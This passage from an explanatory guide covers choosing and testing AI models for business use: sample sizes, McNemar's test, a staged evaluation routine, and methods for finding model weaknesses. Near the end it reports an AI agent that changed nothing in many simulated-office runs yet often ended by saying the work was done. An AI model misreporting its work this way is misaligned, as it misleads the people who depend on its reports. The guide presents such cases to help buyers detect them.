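If the profile and the ranking don't make the choice clear, a small test on real work can settle it. The profile helps you decide which models to test.

### Choosing the finalists

After ruling out the clearly unsuitable models, the buyer needs to test only two or three. These should include the model whose profile best suits the task, the top model in the overall ranking if that is different, and the cheapest model that might be good enough.

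Comparing more finalists raises the risk of finding a difference that is only chance. Three models make three pairs, so a test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time for one pair can wrongly find at least one nearly 15% of the time across all three.

### Running the test

1. Draw a random sample of recent cases, including the awkward ones. Keep a separate batch for adjusting the prompt, because a prompt tuned on the test cases will look better than it is.
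2. Write the scoring rule before looking at any outputs. It is easy to relax a rule for an answer that reads well. Then apply the rule to a blank answer. If the blank scores well, the rule needs changing.
3. Run the finalists on the same cases, with the settings and software they will have in use. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.
4. Compare the models case by case, counting the cases that only the first got right and the cases that only the second got right. Keep the result for every case as well as the totals.
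5. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the kind of work changes.

### How many cases

Suppose one model is really right 90% of the time and another 85%. Researchers usually want a test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the models were equally good, such a test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and it has an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of cases it needs is roughly

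7.85 × variance / gap²,

where 7.85 comes from the 5% level and the 80% power, and the gap here is 0.05.

If each model answers its own sample of cases, the variance is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175, and the test needs about 680 cases per model, or 1,360 in all. If both models answer the same cases, the variance is the share of cases that only one of them gets right, minus the square of the gap. When that share is 10%, the variance is 0.10 − 0.0025 = 0.0975, and the test needs about 300 cases in all.

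The shared test needs fewer cases because neither model can get an easier sample. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which model is better, so only the 10% on which they disagree matter. The better model should be right on three-quarters of those. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 22% of cases, and the shared test would need 680 cases too, though each would still need labelling only once.

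The buyer can judge the result with McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement between the models as a coin toss, as it would be if they were equally good. With 300 cases and 30 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Grynets and colleagues used the test to compare two ways of translating database code. One exactly matched a human translation in 99 of 1,000 cases and the other in 86, which wasn't a significant difference. Detecting a 2-point gap between models that disagree on 10% of cases would take about 1,950 cases, so choosing the cheaper model is often more sensible than looking for a winner.

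Fifty cases can't separate 90% from 85%. Models that disagree on 10% of cases would disagree on about five, and even a 5–0 split isn't significant at the 5% level. The smallest significant result is 6–0, a gap of 12 points. But 50 cases can still do several useful things:

- They can detect a large gap. If the models disagree on a quarter of cases and the true gap is 20 points, the chance of a significant result is about 80%.
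- They can rule out a bad model. A model that is really right 90% of the time would get 40 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time.
- They can reveal common faults. A fault that affects 5% of cases has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 1% has only a 39% chance.

### Turning the test into a routine

A company that often chooses models can keep its tests and reuse them. Grynets and colleagues' method, from October 2026, has eight steps:

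| Step | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Fix the cases, the settings and the measures | Every measure has a unit and a direction |
| Add | Package the application so that different models can run in it | It has to pass a trial run |
| Plan | List the runs and freeze the list | Ordinary code checks the budget and the cases |
| Execute | Run the models and calculate the scores | The costs of the model, the grader and the planning agents stay separate |
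| Inspect | Look for faults in the test, then in the model | An outage doesn't count as a failure |
| Compare | Compare only results from the same conditions | A difference has to exceed the noise |
| Decide | Drop models that miss a requirement or that another model beats all round | A missing result doesn't count as zero |
| Publish | Put the results on dashboards and watch for changes | Each chart shows only comparable results |

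They built tests for three applications: a system that translates Oracle database code into PostgreSQL, a chatbot that answers questions from documentation, and an agent that handles support requests in a simulated office.

Grynets and colleagues screened nine models for the chatbot, then ran three finalists three times on each of five scenarios. All three finalists passed every scenario. Average correctness was 0.995 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.989 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of the differences was significant. They chose Terra, estimating an 83% chance that its true average was the highest. But when they ran the chosen setup on all ten of their scenarios, it failed five.

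Under the paper's rule for noise, a difference between two models counts as an effect only if it is larger than the ranges of their repeated scores (highest minus lowest) added together. Suppose one model scores 80, 82 and 84, and another scores 86, 88 and 90. The averages differ by 6 points, but the ranges add up to 8, so this isn't an effect. It is labeled "suggestive" instead, because an ordinary significance test (Welch's t-test) finds the difference significant. A comparison with only one run per model is labeled "unreplicated", and many of the paper's own comparisons are of this kind.

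The rule rarely finds a difference where none exists, but it misses many real ones. In Grynets and colleagues' simulations, it became less sensitive as they added runs, because more scores tend to span a wider range. With ten runs per model, it could only detect differences more than five times as large as those the ordinary test could detect. The ordinary test is therefore the better choice for a buyer with five or more runs. Neither method accounts for the chance that the cases are unrepresentative, because every run uses the same ones.

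The most useful part of the paper may be its list of faults in its own tests. One network outage was recorded as 109 failed translations. An empty translation outscored the real system on every headline measure the researchers had published up to that point, partly because their measure treated two blank outputs as identical and Oracle itself printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code. When the researchers read 61 failures by hand, only 27 were real translation errors. In another 14, the translation had correctly reproduced an error that Oracle also gives, and most of the rest came from bad test inputs or limits of the test software. A buyer should therefore read the failures to check whether the model caused them.

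The method also has rules for retesting. The company can run a new model on the existing test, and the old results remain valid. If it changes the set of cases or the prompt, or upgrades the scoring software, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so it has to test every finalist again. If a vendor may have changed a hosted model without notice, the company can rerun the frozen plan and compare the results.

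### Finding where a model is weak

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such differences automatically.

EvalTree first has a language model describe the skill each question needs. It then sorts similar descriptions into groups, splits each group into smaller ones, and has the language model name every group. This produces a tree, with the whole benchmark at the top and single questions at the bottom.

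The user chooses an accuracy threshold, such as 60%. EvalTree starts with the broadest group and works down, looking for groups in which the model's accuracy is significantly below the threshold. It reports a group only if all its larger subgroups are also significantly below it. For example, if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic sums, EvalTree reports abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

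Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods on MATH and on a set of real chatbot requests. Models scored lower on new questions testing the weaknesses EvalTree found than on questions testing those the other methods found. EvalTree was also usually better at recovering ten weaknesses the researchers had planted in artificial results. Training a model on new examples aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree reported raised its MATH accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics examples. Finding 20 weaknesses with the other methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much in language model use as with EvalTree.

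EvalTree needs a lot of results, though. It used 4,000 MATH questions to find weaknesses. In a group of 20 cases, a model's accuracy is significantly below 85% only if it gets 13 or fewer right. EvalTree also runs many significance tests without correcting for their number, so some of the weaknesses it reports will be due to chance. For a local test of 300 cases, reading the 30 or 40 errors is simpler.

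A low score in one group can also come from how the responses were scored. EvalTree found a group of Chatbot Arena requests on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

EvalTree can find only weaknesses that the existing questions test. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) looks for other weaknesses by having a second model write new questions. This second model receives the tested model's right and wrong answers on an existing benchmark, often with the reasoning behind them. It proposes a possible cause of failure and writes questions to test it. The program keeps varied questions that the tested model gets wrong, then groups them by type of failure and describes each type.

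The method produced hundreds of descriptions of model weaknesses, compared with eight from a similar earlier method. For instance, OpenAI's o3-mini had trouble with legal questions that relied heavily on hypotheticals, and tended to accept false claims that a question repeated. GPT-4o confused historical law with current law. Questions written to make a strong model fail usually made weaker models fail too.

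Producing about 50 usable questions by task elicitation takes roughly a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The sets are small and noisy compared with ordinary benchmarks, so a person should check the answers. Task elicitation is more useful for suggesting kinds of case to include in the local test than for estimating error rates or ranking models. It keeps only questions that the model got wrong, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the error rate in use, and using them to compare that model with another would be unfair.

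### Testing without right answers

Correct answers are expensive to prepare. *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of estimating a model's score without them, using ten datasets and mainly one small model, Llama 3 8B.

The simplest method, averaging the model's confidence in its answers, was off by 28.7 points on average. The best method measured the model's uncertainty in three ways and used labelled questions to learn how uncertainty relates to the score. Its average error was 3.4 points. Assuming that the model would score the same as it had on labelled questions from the same dataset was almost as accurate, with an error of 3.5 points.

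Estimates for a different kind of data were much less reliable. The lowest error from any method was under 4 points between two sets of product and film reviews, but 26 points between two sets of reading questions. Most of Hu and colleagues' methods also need the model's probabilities, which many online services don't provide.

Estimates of this kind are too weak to choose between models whose scores are a few points apart, or to approve a model for work where errors have serious consequences. They may be good enough for monitoring a model that the buyer has already tested, as long as the work stays similar.

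A buyer who only wants to know which of two models is better can also save labelling by checking only the cases where their answers differ. When both models give the same short answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that case can't show which is better. Suppose models Q and R, from the earlier contract example, pick out the same clause in 260 of 300 contracts. Only the other 40 need checking, which at $4 each costs $160 instead of $1,200.

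This doesn't show how accurate either model is. Grynets and colleagues warn that agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data. To estimate accuracy, the buyer also has to check a random sample of the 260. This shortcut doesn't work for long reports, where no two answers are identical.

### Signs that a profile has misled

One sign is that the errors are concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose a model gets 270 of 300 contracts right, but 15 of its 30 errors are among the 30 scanned contracts. It is right on 94% of ordinary contracts and 50% of scans, so the buyer should handle scans another way. In the simulated office, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed many jobs with several steps but sent no email on any of the email-writing tasks. The test's design may partly explain this, since 15 of the 49 tasks needed an address that no tool could supply.

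A reversed ranking is harder to interpret. If the profile predicted 96% for one model and 92% for the other, a reversal is unsurprising, because such predictions are often off by several points. If it predicted 90% and 70% and the second model clearly does better, the buyer should first look for cut-off or misread answers. If there are none, the cases that only the second model got right may show which ability the profile missed.

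The most expensive warning sign is a model that succeeds in tests and then fails in use, which a company can easily miss if it relies on the system's own reports. After a round of fixes, Grynets and colleagues' translation system accepted 21 more of its own translations, but the number shown to behave like Oracle rose by only 10, to 108 of 216. In the simulated office, GPT-4o changed nothing in 27 of 49 runs, and about half of those runs ended with a final answer that the work was done.

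To catch such failures, someone should regularly check a random sample of finished work with the scoring rule from the original test. If the model got 90% right in that test but only 40 of 50 recent cases right, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The buyer should look for a change in the model or the work, and test the finalists again on recent cases.
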